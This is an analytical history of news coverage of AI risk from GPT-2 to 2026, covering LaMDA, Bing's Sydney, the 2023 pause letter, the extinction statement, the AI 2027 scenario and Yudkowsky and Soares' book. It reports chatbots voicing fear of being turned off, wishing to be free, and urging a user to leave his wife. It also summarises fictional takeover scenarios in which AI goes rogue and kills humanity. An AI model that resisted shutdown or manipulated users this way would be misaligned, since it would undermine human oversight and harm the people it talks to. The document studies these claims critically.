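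OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model on 5 November, by which time it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". People surveyed by Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. But OpenAI also reported that a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detection program detected about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

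The lack of apparent misuse over nine months does not prove that the original worry about GPT-2 was foolish. For most of that time only a small group had the full model, although other researchers had built a copy by August for about $50,000 in computing costs. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its policy director, Jack Clark, had told MIT Technology Review in February that the technology would need one or two years to mature before it was useful for disinformation. The release did show that OpenAI had never thought GPT-2 should be withheld permanently.

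The Next Web wrote that the general public "likely still believes" the scary version, because people see headlines as they scroll and seldom read the sober follow-ups. That is plausible, but the site had no survey to support it.

### The Guardian's robot essay

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and two months later began giving access to selected people who had asked for it, according to *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. On 8 September the Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?"

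People had chosen the essay's subject and its opening. The instructions, quoted in The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), were to write about 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". They came with an introduction in which the speaker says it is an AI, says many people think it is a threat to humanity, and quotes Hawking's warning. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, gave both to GPT-3, which produced eight essays. The Guardian's editors then combined them into one.

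The published text said that AI "will not destroy humans. Believe me." It also said "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind", which Nerdist's *Cutting-Edge AI Writes Essay Convincing Us It's Harmless* treated as the one slip in an otherwise "essentially flawless" piece. Neither statement was evidence of what an AI would do. GPT-3 could produce reassurances and threats equally well, because it was given a text about whether AI would destroy humanity and continued it with the kinds of sentences people write on that subject.

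The editors explained most of this in a note beneath the essay. They wrote that they could have run any one of the eight versions whole but had picked the best parts of each to show the program's range of styles. They said they "cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged the order of them in some places", a statement quoted in an explainer by RMIT, a university in Melbourne. The editors compared this to editing a human writer and said it had taken less time than editing many human opinion pieces.

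Researchers objected that the note contradicted the headline. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, called the project "an absolute joke" and said it would have been interesting to publish the eight original essays instead. The science writer Martin Robbins compared it to pasting together lines from dozens of spam emails and claiming the spammers had composed *Hamlet*. The poet and programmer Allison Parrish later told Smith, an editor at California magazine, that crediting AI was like crediting the Pharaoh, instead of the workers, for the pyramids.

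The editors' comparison with ordinary editing misses the point of these complaints. When a newspaper tidies up a politician's article, readers are not using it to judge whether the politician can write, whereas the program's ability was the whole story here. If each essay was as long as requested, the editors had about 4,000 words to choose from. Because the Guardian did not print the full essays, readers could not tell whether the rest was nearly as good or mostly nonsense.

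A few days later the Guardian ran a reply by Albert Fox Cahn, "A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3", which argued that the program was impressive but useless without human input and editing. By then other sites had spread the original claim. Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* said the piece was "written entirely by an AI". Porr said that everything in the essay came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim", so the program had written the sentences after people chose the topic, and people had then put them in order and discarded the failures.

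### The engineer and the chatbot

On 11 June 2022, the Washington Post published *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), a story that came from a single employee, Blake Lemoine of Google's Responsible AI group. Lemoine's job was to find out whether the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, showed prejudice, for example against certain religions (Michigan Public, *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, 2022). While testing it, he noticed that its replies referred to its rights and personhood, and he questioned it further. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own.

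Lemoine's evidence was his conversations with LaMDA. He told the Post that if he had not known it was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who knew physics. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* noted that he had been more cautious about LaMDA's sentience in an internal report, where he wrote, "We can't answer that question definitively at this point". According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he transcribed nine conversations. In one, the chatbot said that it was a person and that it feared being turned off. Google put him on leave in early June for breaching confidentiality, because he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. A Google spokesperson told the Post that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against ...".

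The Post's headline was fairer than those about GPT-2 and GPT-3 because it presented the claim as one man's belief. Experts also replied within two days. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) pointed out that people have always attributed human traits to machines, and that the machines were becoming persuasive. LaMDA's developers had trained it on 1.56 trillion words of text, much of it from web forums and Wikipedia, to imitate human conversation, so one would expect it to talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had any.

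Some outlets focused on danger. Johnson (2022) began *Google Engineer Makes Alarming Claim About Chatbot*, a summary for the news site Newser, by asking whether "our computer overlords" had arrived. Johnson wrote that if Lemoine was right, this might be the first step of a "sci-fi nightmare that critics of AI have long warned about".

Critics such as Bostrom and Piper had warned about an AI's abilities and goals, not its feelings, and a sentient chatbot might be harmless. Lemoine worried about what people might do to LaMDA, so he found it a lawyer.

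LaMDA had only produced sentences about a fear of being turned off, while talking to someone who was asking about its inner life. Those sentences made the two questions especially easy to confuse, because readers of Piper's article had already met the idea of an AI that resists shutdown, and LaMDA seemed to be saying that it did not want to be shut down.

This confusion may have led some readers to conclude that a dangerous machine had become conscious. Others, seeing experts call the sentience claim ridiculous, may have decided that all warnings about advanced AI were just as ridiculous. No one seems to have measured which reaction was more common.

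Lemoine was unhappy with how the story developed. In *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* (Guterl, 2022), he told Newsweek that sentience was unknowable and something of a distraction, and that the story had "gone very far away from what I was originally trying to do". Google had assigned him to find out whether LaMDA was prejudiced, and that question received far less attention.

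### Who could test the systems

In all three cases, readers depended on the few people who had access to the systems or their unedited output. OpenAI decided who could try GPT-2 and gave reporters access before independent researchers. It also chose the first users of GPT-3, and only Porr and the Guardian could compare the published essay with the eight originals. Google had not opened LaMDA to the public, so outsiders had to weigh Lemoine's transcripts against the company's word. The experts who dismissed his claim had good general reasons, but most had presumably never used the system.

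Calling an independent expert, as journalists usually do, therefore worked less well for these models than it does for a new drug or a bridge design. Experts could explain how language models work and say when a headline went too far, but they could seldom describe results from their own tests of the model. That gave companies and their employees unusual influence over the first version of each story, and researchers have since measured how heavily AI news relies on industry sources. Companies could still receive unfavourable coverage, as Google did.

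ChatGPT made it much easier for the public to check such stories. When a New York Times columnist published his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, many of his readers had already talked to a similar program.

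## The extinction warnings of spring 2023

Between 16 February and 30 May 2023, five warnings about advanced AI became international news: a newspaper column, a petition, an opinion essay, a profile of a scientist and a one-sentence statement. In mid-March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Readers could now try such programs themselves, but they still relied on others to judge where the technology was going.

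### A columnist and the Bing chatbot

In February Microsoft let a small group of testers try a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology to hold long conversations. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day. Two days later, in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) reported that the chatbot had called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

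Roose reported that he had trouble sleeping, but he did not argue that AI would destroy humanity. His admission that he had rolled his eyes at Blake Lemoine the year before made him a more persuasive witness than someone who had always been inclined to believe. He still thought Sydney was not sentient and pointed out that it could talk about hacking computers but not do it. But he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with chatbots. He now worried that chatbots would learn to persuade people to do harm, and might one day carry out "dangerous acts" of their own.

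The Times also published the full transcript, so readers could check Roose's account, which they could not do with the Guardian's GPT-3 essay. The transcript shows that the chatbot produced the most frightening lines only after Roose prompted for them. At first, it wrote that it did not want to change any of its rules. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires. The chatbot replied that it did not know whether it had one. Roose asked it to try to tap into that self and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot then warned that "this is not the real me" and wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

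Roose wrote in his column that these were the thoughts the chatbot would have if it had a shadow self, but the headline over the transcript, "I Want to Be Alive", left out that condition. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, read the log as improvised theatre, in which a performer goes along with whatever a partner proposes. That reading fits the dark wishes well, but it fits the declarations of love less well because Roose had not asked for them and kept trying to change the subject, once by asking for help buying a rake.

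Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that its length might have contributed to the odd answers. He said he did not know why the chatbot had told Roose it loved him. That admission was more important than the love story for anyone worried about whether people can control AI, but it appeared well down the column.

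The choice of outlet greatly affected how far the story spread. Fortune (2023) reported that the Times had put the exchange on its front page, and that the chatbot had unsettled users months earlier, when few people outside the test noticed. By 18 February, Microsoft and OpenAI were hurrying to reassure the public (Mollman, 2023).

### The pause letter and its headlines

On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had complained about Terminator pictures, released an open letter dated a week earlier. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage at which developers create a model, so people could have kept using GPT-4 and earlier models. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories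 would not agree to one quickly. During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute said it was not asking for "a pause on AI development in general".

The letter's reasons combined the present-harms and extinction frames, though it did not use the word "extinction". It listed propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. It also listed measures that would take much longer than six months, including new regulators, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and watermarks to identify AI-generated content.

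The headlines were broader than the request:

- BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* left out both the time limit and the threshold, although the story gave both within a few lines.
- Fortune (2023) turned the pause into a six-month ban on creating powerful AI.
- The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* made AI as a whole the thing to be paused. It also quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" without the last two words, so it made the remedy sound more drastic and the danger less so.

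Within two days the Future of Life Institute had published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not imply a ban on all AI research. These conditions made the request modest, but a headline could not include them all. Nobody who read past the first paragraph of the BBC story would have been badly misled. But someone who thought the signatories wanted to stop AI could dismiss them as cranks, or agree with them, without considering a six-month delay to the next few models. In April, pollsters asked the public about versions of the idea.

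All three headlines also named Musk. He was fourth on the institute's list of prominent signatories, after the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and had advised on the text, but Musk was much better known, and the press had sought his views on this subject since 2014. His name drew attention to the letter but also suspicion, because he had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters it was "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk's foundation was, however, a major donor to the institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* at first called it the primary donor, which Reuters later corrected.

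The experts in the Reuters headline were researchers whose work the letter cited. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the letter neglected harms already happening, as did many critics of the focus on extinction that spring. She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. The letter set no threshold, so journalists and companies had to guess how many projects would have to stop.

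Some of the letter's signatures were disputed. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported that the name of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, one of the companies the letter asked to stop, had briefly appeared on the list and then disappeared, and that Time could not verify every signature. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the news site Pirate Wires, quoted the institute's Anthony Aguirre as saying that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name later reappeared near the top of the list, as did that of the rapper Ja Rule. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also reported disputed signatures for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping,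 and for Yann LeCun, by then chief scientist at Meta, who said publicly that he did not support the letter. According to a Twitter user's note in the Birdwatch Archive, CNN had to correct a story that counted Gates among the signatories.

The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before the agreed release time, and that pranksters had added names before it was ready to check them. It stopped displaying new names until it could catch up. The confirmed signatories included Musk and Bengio, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, so a handful of forgeries did not change how much support the letter had. They still did damage, because a petition is news because of who has signed it, and for the first day or so reporters could not be sure who had.

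### Yudkowsky's essay in Time

On 29 March, Time's website published another response to the letter, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Piper had introduced to Vox readers in 2018. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky said he had not signed the letter because he thought its proposals did not go far enough. He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die".

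Yudkowsky shared the familiar worry that an AI might be indifferent to people, and wrote that nobody knew how to make one care. He argued that keeping such an AI inside a computer would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, and a clever enough AI could use those proteins to build something of its own. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he expected the first failure with such an AI to leave nobody alive to learn from it. AI research had taken more than 60 years to get this far, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, so a six-month pause would make little difference. He also wrote that these dangers did not depend on whether AI was conscious, a distinction that coverage of LaMDA had blurred.

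Because Yudkowsky was writing an opinion essay, he could set out his whole case without the paragraph of disagreement that a news story would have included. He could also explain the policy he drew from it, which a reporter would probably have cut to a phrase. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track all sales of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and lower the legal limit on computing power over time. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept "some risk of nuclear exchange".

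Those two phrases soon became the most disputed part of the essay. Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had called for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. In replies added on 30 and 31 March, he wrote that laws and treaties always rest on force and that he had only been honest about it. He said he had meant that a country might retaliate with nuclear weapons if its data centre were bombed, and that this risk was worth taking.

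Yudkowsky was right about the nuclear weapons, since *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* never proposes using them first. His critics had a better case on force in general. On LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, one commenter pointed out that bombing a country that had never signed the treaty is not treaty enforcement. Yudkowsky conceded that such a policy would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Whether the policy would also be reasonable depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who put the risk of doom below 20 percent, called the plan "absolutely insane" but thought it made sense for someone as certain as Yudkowsky.

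The essay reached well beyond Yudkowsky's usual readers. Business Insider reported his call to "shut it all down", and a journalist asked about the subject at a White House briefing. Many of his sympathisers worried about how strangers would react. One of them reported, in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, having sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI or belong to the movement. Two of the friends accepted the need for caution without accepting the argument. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but trusted the experts enough to favour a drastic slowdown. The other agreed that there should be safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to generalise from, but few other readers' reactions were recorded at the time.

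In his Time article, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about a little girl, Nina, who had lost a tooth, and described "the insider conversation" as grief that she would not get a chance to grow up. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this was the conversation of people at the extreme end of expert opinion, which an ordinary reader of Time could not know.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies modern chatbots, and journalists often called him the "godfather of AI". On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left his part-time job at Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI. Metz (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, noted that he had not signed the pause letter and had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he resigned.

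According to Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), Hinton's immediate worry was that realistic fake images would leave people unable to tell what was true. He also worried that AI might later take jobs, and might even get rid of humanity if it learned to write code and run it without human help. He had once thought this was a long way off, but told the Times, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

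Hinton was a new kind of source for the general press. Musk and Hawking were famous for other things, and Yudkowsky had been predicting disaster for two decades, whereas Hinton had helped create the technology and had only recently become alarmed by it. His change of mind deserves some weight, since he had little to gain from saying that his life's work might be a catastrophe. But a profile conveys an expert's conclusion much better than the reasons for it, and readers who learned that Hinton was frightened learned rather little about how a program that writes its own code would come to kill anyone.

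Reports of Hinton's regret also became more dramatic as other outlets repeated them. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* followed the Times in writing that he "partly regrets" his contribution. Fortune's headline for Prakash (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, said that he regretted his life's work and left out "partly".

Hinton himself objected on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could talk about AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". Metz had not made that accusation outright, but it is the natural inference from a sentence about a man who waits until he has quit before criticising his employer. The correction changes the story from one about a whistleblower to one about a 75-year-old scientist who wanted to speak without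 a conflict of interest. That story was duller, and a tweet was unlikely to reach as many people as the first version. By 2 May the German broadcaster DW was running *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). A day later The Christian Science Monitor remarked that sounding the alarm about AI had become "a popular pastime", taken up by people as different as Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

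### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the last of the five warnings on 30 May. In a single 22-word sentence, more than 350 signatories called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies that many people would have considered most likely to create that risk.

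The centre had avoided several of the pause letter's difficulties. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff had verified signatories by email or personal contact. The one-sentence statement contained no deadline, threshold or policy, so headlines had no proposed remedy to misreport. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose, who reported the story for the Times, that this was deliberate. A long list of proposals "dilutes the message", he said, and a short sentence could unite people who disagreed about exactly what might go wrong and what to do about it. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private.

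The 30 May statement is good evidence that cranks, celebrities and outsiders were not the only people who took extinction from AI seriously, but poor evidence of how likely extinction is. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred and someone who put it at one in two could both have signed it in good faith. The statement also gave no reasons. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, observed that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how the disaster would happen.

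The coverage overstated the sentence in one respect. Its signatories compared AI with nuclear war as a priority but did not claim that it was as dangerous. Roose nevertheless told readers that they considered it a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, and Zahn (2023) wrote of "the threat of mass extinction" in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, for ABC News. The centre's own press release supported this reading, with the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

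Other journalists asked why executives would sign. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) suggested that the statement's lack of detail attracted them, because the sentence exaggerated the power of their products without committing their companies to anything. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, which would have required the companies to give something up, and this contrast supports Fortune's suspicion. The executives may still have been sincere. Altman also told the Senate that month that he wanted regulation, and Hinton and Bengio, who had no such products to sell, signed the same statement.

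### "Half of AI researchers"

Signatures show that some experts were worried but not how many. In 2018 Piper had claimed more agreement among AI experts than her evidence supported. By 2023 writers had a figure that seemed to measure how widespread the worry was. In its popular version, half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction.

Two opinion pieces in the New York Times cited the 10 percent figure that March. The columnist Ezra Klein quoted the survey question in full and gave 10 percent as the median answer, meaning that at least half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. Twelve days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash. They wrote that the survey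 covered more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. All three signed the pause letter.

The research group AI Impacts had conducted the survey in 2022. It contacted about 4,300 people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, replied. Many worked at universities, and the sample was not limited to people who had built the leading companies' systems. AI Impacts gave different questions to different respondents, and only 162 people answered the question Klein quoted, about how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant about 81 people, and people who repeated the claim usually left out disempowerment, which humans could survive.

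Another 149 people answered the same question without the mention of losing control. It asked for the chance that future AI advances of any kind would cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent, half the first group's figure. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. Either the two small groups happened to differ, or the mention of losing control made people more worried.

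The popular version had better support in a question that more of the respondents answered. It asked them to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. Most reporters chose the more alarming version, that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of something that bad, though they could as truthfully have written that the typical researcher put it at one in twenty.

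AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 on a much larger scale, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 people who replied had published in at least one of six conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10 percent or more, and the median estimate was either 5 or 10 percent. The earlier figure of "half", which was based on 81 people, was at the top of the new range.

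The response rate was still only about 15 percent, and nobody knows whether the researchers who didn't reply were less worried than those who did. The 2023 answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. Answers that shift by nearly 70 years between such similar questions can't establish a 5 or 10 percent probability of extinction, but the survey still makes it hard to argue that only a fringe of the field was worried.

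## Coverage of AI 2027 and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned as chief executive within five days, after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. The board explained so little that journalists turned to a conflict they already knew. The Economist described the affair as part of a split between "doomers", who thought AI might destroy humanity, and "boomers", who wanted to build it faster. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. This framing had some basis, since some of the directors who voted against Altman had ties to effective altruism. But the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, denied that the board had acted because of a specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm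 that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust. Much of the press had presented a dispute about trust as a contest over human survival, which the people who feared extinction appeared to have lost.

Extinction then seems to have received less news coverage. In the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) recalled that "the panic settled". ChatGPT no longer shocked anyone, chatbots were telling people to put glue on pizza, and AI executives had begun to say that Chinese AI was a greater danger than rogue AI. Wong gave no count of articles, so this is one journalist's impression. The subject was still in the news in June 2024, when a group of current and former employees of AI companies publicly asked for the right to warn about the risks of their work. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that he saw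 a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

### A scenario with a year in its title

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly. He then led the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, where he worked with Eli Lifland, an AI researcher with a good record of forecasting world events. The group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn them into a story, *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month.

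The plot of AI 2027 depends on AI that speeds up AI research. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds data centres that can train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Its model Agent-1 takes over much of the company's engineering, so the company builds the more capable Agent-2 sooner, and each new model speeds up work on the next. AI becomes a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman researcher by the middle of the year. Soon afterwards it is so far ahead of human researchers that it is in effect designing its own successors. By late 2027 Agent-4 is making a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatens to go rogue. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control. In the other, it keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and in 2030 a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological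 weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

Kevin Roose introduced the scenario to New York Times readers in a column that newspapers elsewhere reprinted, including Malaysia's The Star, as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction", described its authors' ties to effective altruism, and quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that it did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose himself was not convinced that an AI that was superhuman at coding would automatically pick up the other skills it needed to reach general intelligence. The column was fair, but it opened with spies stealing American AI secrets in 2027, and its headline contained both "forecast" and "predicts".

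The authors had encouraged that reading. Kokotajlo told Roose, "We predict that AIs will continue to improve" until they are better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". But in a footnote to *AI 2027*, the authors explained that their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later than the story's, and that the story showed "something like our mode".

The mode of a forecast is the most likely year, while the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 17 percent chance and 2029 a 13 percent chance, and spreads the other 50 percent over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. A story set in 2027 then uses the best single guess for the year, but that guess is four times as likely to be wrong as right. Few readers could have worked this out from a report called *AI 2027*,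 and the one sentence that would have helped them was in a footnote.

### The revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland soon began to push back their dates. In May 2025 Kokotajlo told Ross Douthat, another New York Times columnist, that the future was very hard to predict and that he was now guessing 2028. Douthat replied that an extra year of human civilisation was "very exciting". By August Kokotajlo and Lifland had told Wong that their timeline to superintelligence had lengthened. Wong reported this in part of one sentence, well into a long article.

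In January 2026, the Guardian reported the delay under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead complained that the press had misrepresented them, because they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. Their footnote shows that they were right about this. But reporters were also right that the forecasts had moved later, and the group could have expected people to hold it to the year in the title of AI 2027.

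The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. The group had begun tracking a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again.

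General-interest outlets seem to have given the shorter forecasts less attention than the original scenario or the delay. One innocent reason is that a delayed catastrophe makes an easier headline than a quarterly blog post about a median forecast. Still, someone who relied on newspapers could easily have believed in August 2026 that the AI 2027 group was still pushing its dates back, when it had by then moved them earlier twice.

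### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, two and a half years after Yudkowsky made his case in an essay in Time. The timing was not ideal. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post about a December 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, called it "something of a letdown". Talk of an AI bubble was also drowning out other subjects.

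In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. They say that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands how those numbers produce its behaviour. Training that rewards success will tend to produce a system that pursues goals, but not necessarily the goals its makers had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares then make the familiar argument that an indifferent superintelligence would use up what people need. They add that it would win any conflict with humans, just as a strong chess program beats a human player even though nobody can predict its moves. They conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide and enforce the ban as they enforce nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

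The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. It releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that humanity has to turn to AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not expect these particular events, and that a superintelligence would have many other ways to win.

The book sold well. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on a forum for people interested in AI risk, reported that it ranked seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported that it also reached second place in Apple's British nonfiction chart. However, a place in the New York Times top ten may have required only thousands of sales in a week. When the book had about 5,000 pre-orders, supporters estimated that 20,000 more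 would put it first.

Many more people must have come across the title in the news. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) listed a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky and interviews with Semafor and the podcast Hard Fork. The book's website later added NPR, CNN, the BBC, the magazine of the retirement organisation AARP, and War Room, the programme of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Mowshowitz quoted an admirer of the book who warned that most conversations about it would be with people who had not read it. Those people would know the book's conclusion and perhaps how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* reported that Yudkowsky had put the odds of extinction at 99.5 percent and Soares "above 95 percent".

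### What the reviewers disputed

Several British reviewers were impressed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong, and the Guardian made it book of the day. Kelsey Piper, who had argued with Yudkowsky for years about parts of his case, reviewed it for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* She agreed that people could not outwit a true superintelligence, and compared plans to contain it to a cookie raid planned by five-year-olds, who do not know which clues will give them away. She thought even a perfect plan would fail because nobody would follow it carefully.

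Piper complained that the book relied on two premises it barely defended. The first is that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answered questions honestly but had no long-term goals. The second is that there is no point in waiting for further warning signs. If the first premise is wrong, companies might build a much better ChatGPT and get cures for cancer without creating a rival. Piper did not find this very reassuring, since the companies were already building agents that act on their own, and she concluded that no one should be building superintelligence. But she called the book the most frustrating she had read in several years, because she had to reconstruct half of its argument herself.

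James Ball (2025), reviewing the book for the Spectator in *The end is nigh*, found the same gap and was much less forgiving. He accepted its account of how current AI works, but wrote that it then "skips over the route" to a far more advanced system and the reasons why safeguards would have to fail. Ball also objected to the proposed remedy, a ban that nuclear powers would enforce by promising to attack any country that broke it. He thought this might well start a nuclear war that would destroy humanity before AI could, and that China was unlikely to stand by while the United States bombed North Korea over AI research. Critics had raised much the same objection to Yudkowsky's essay in Time in 2023.

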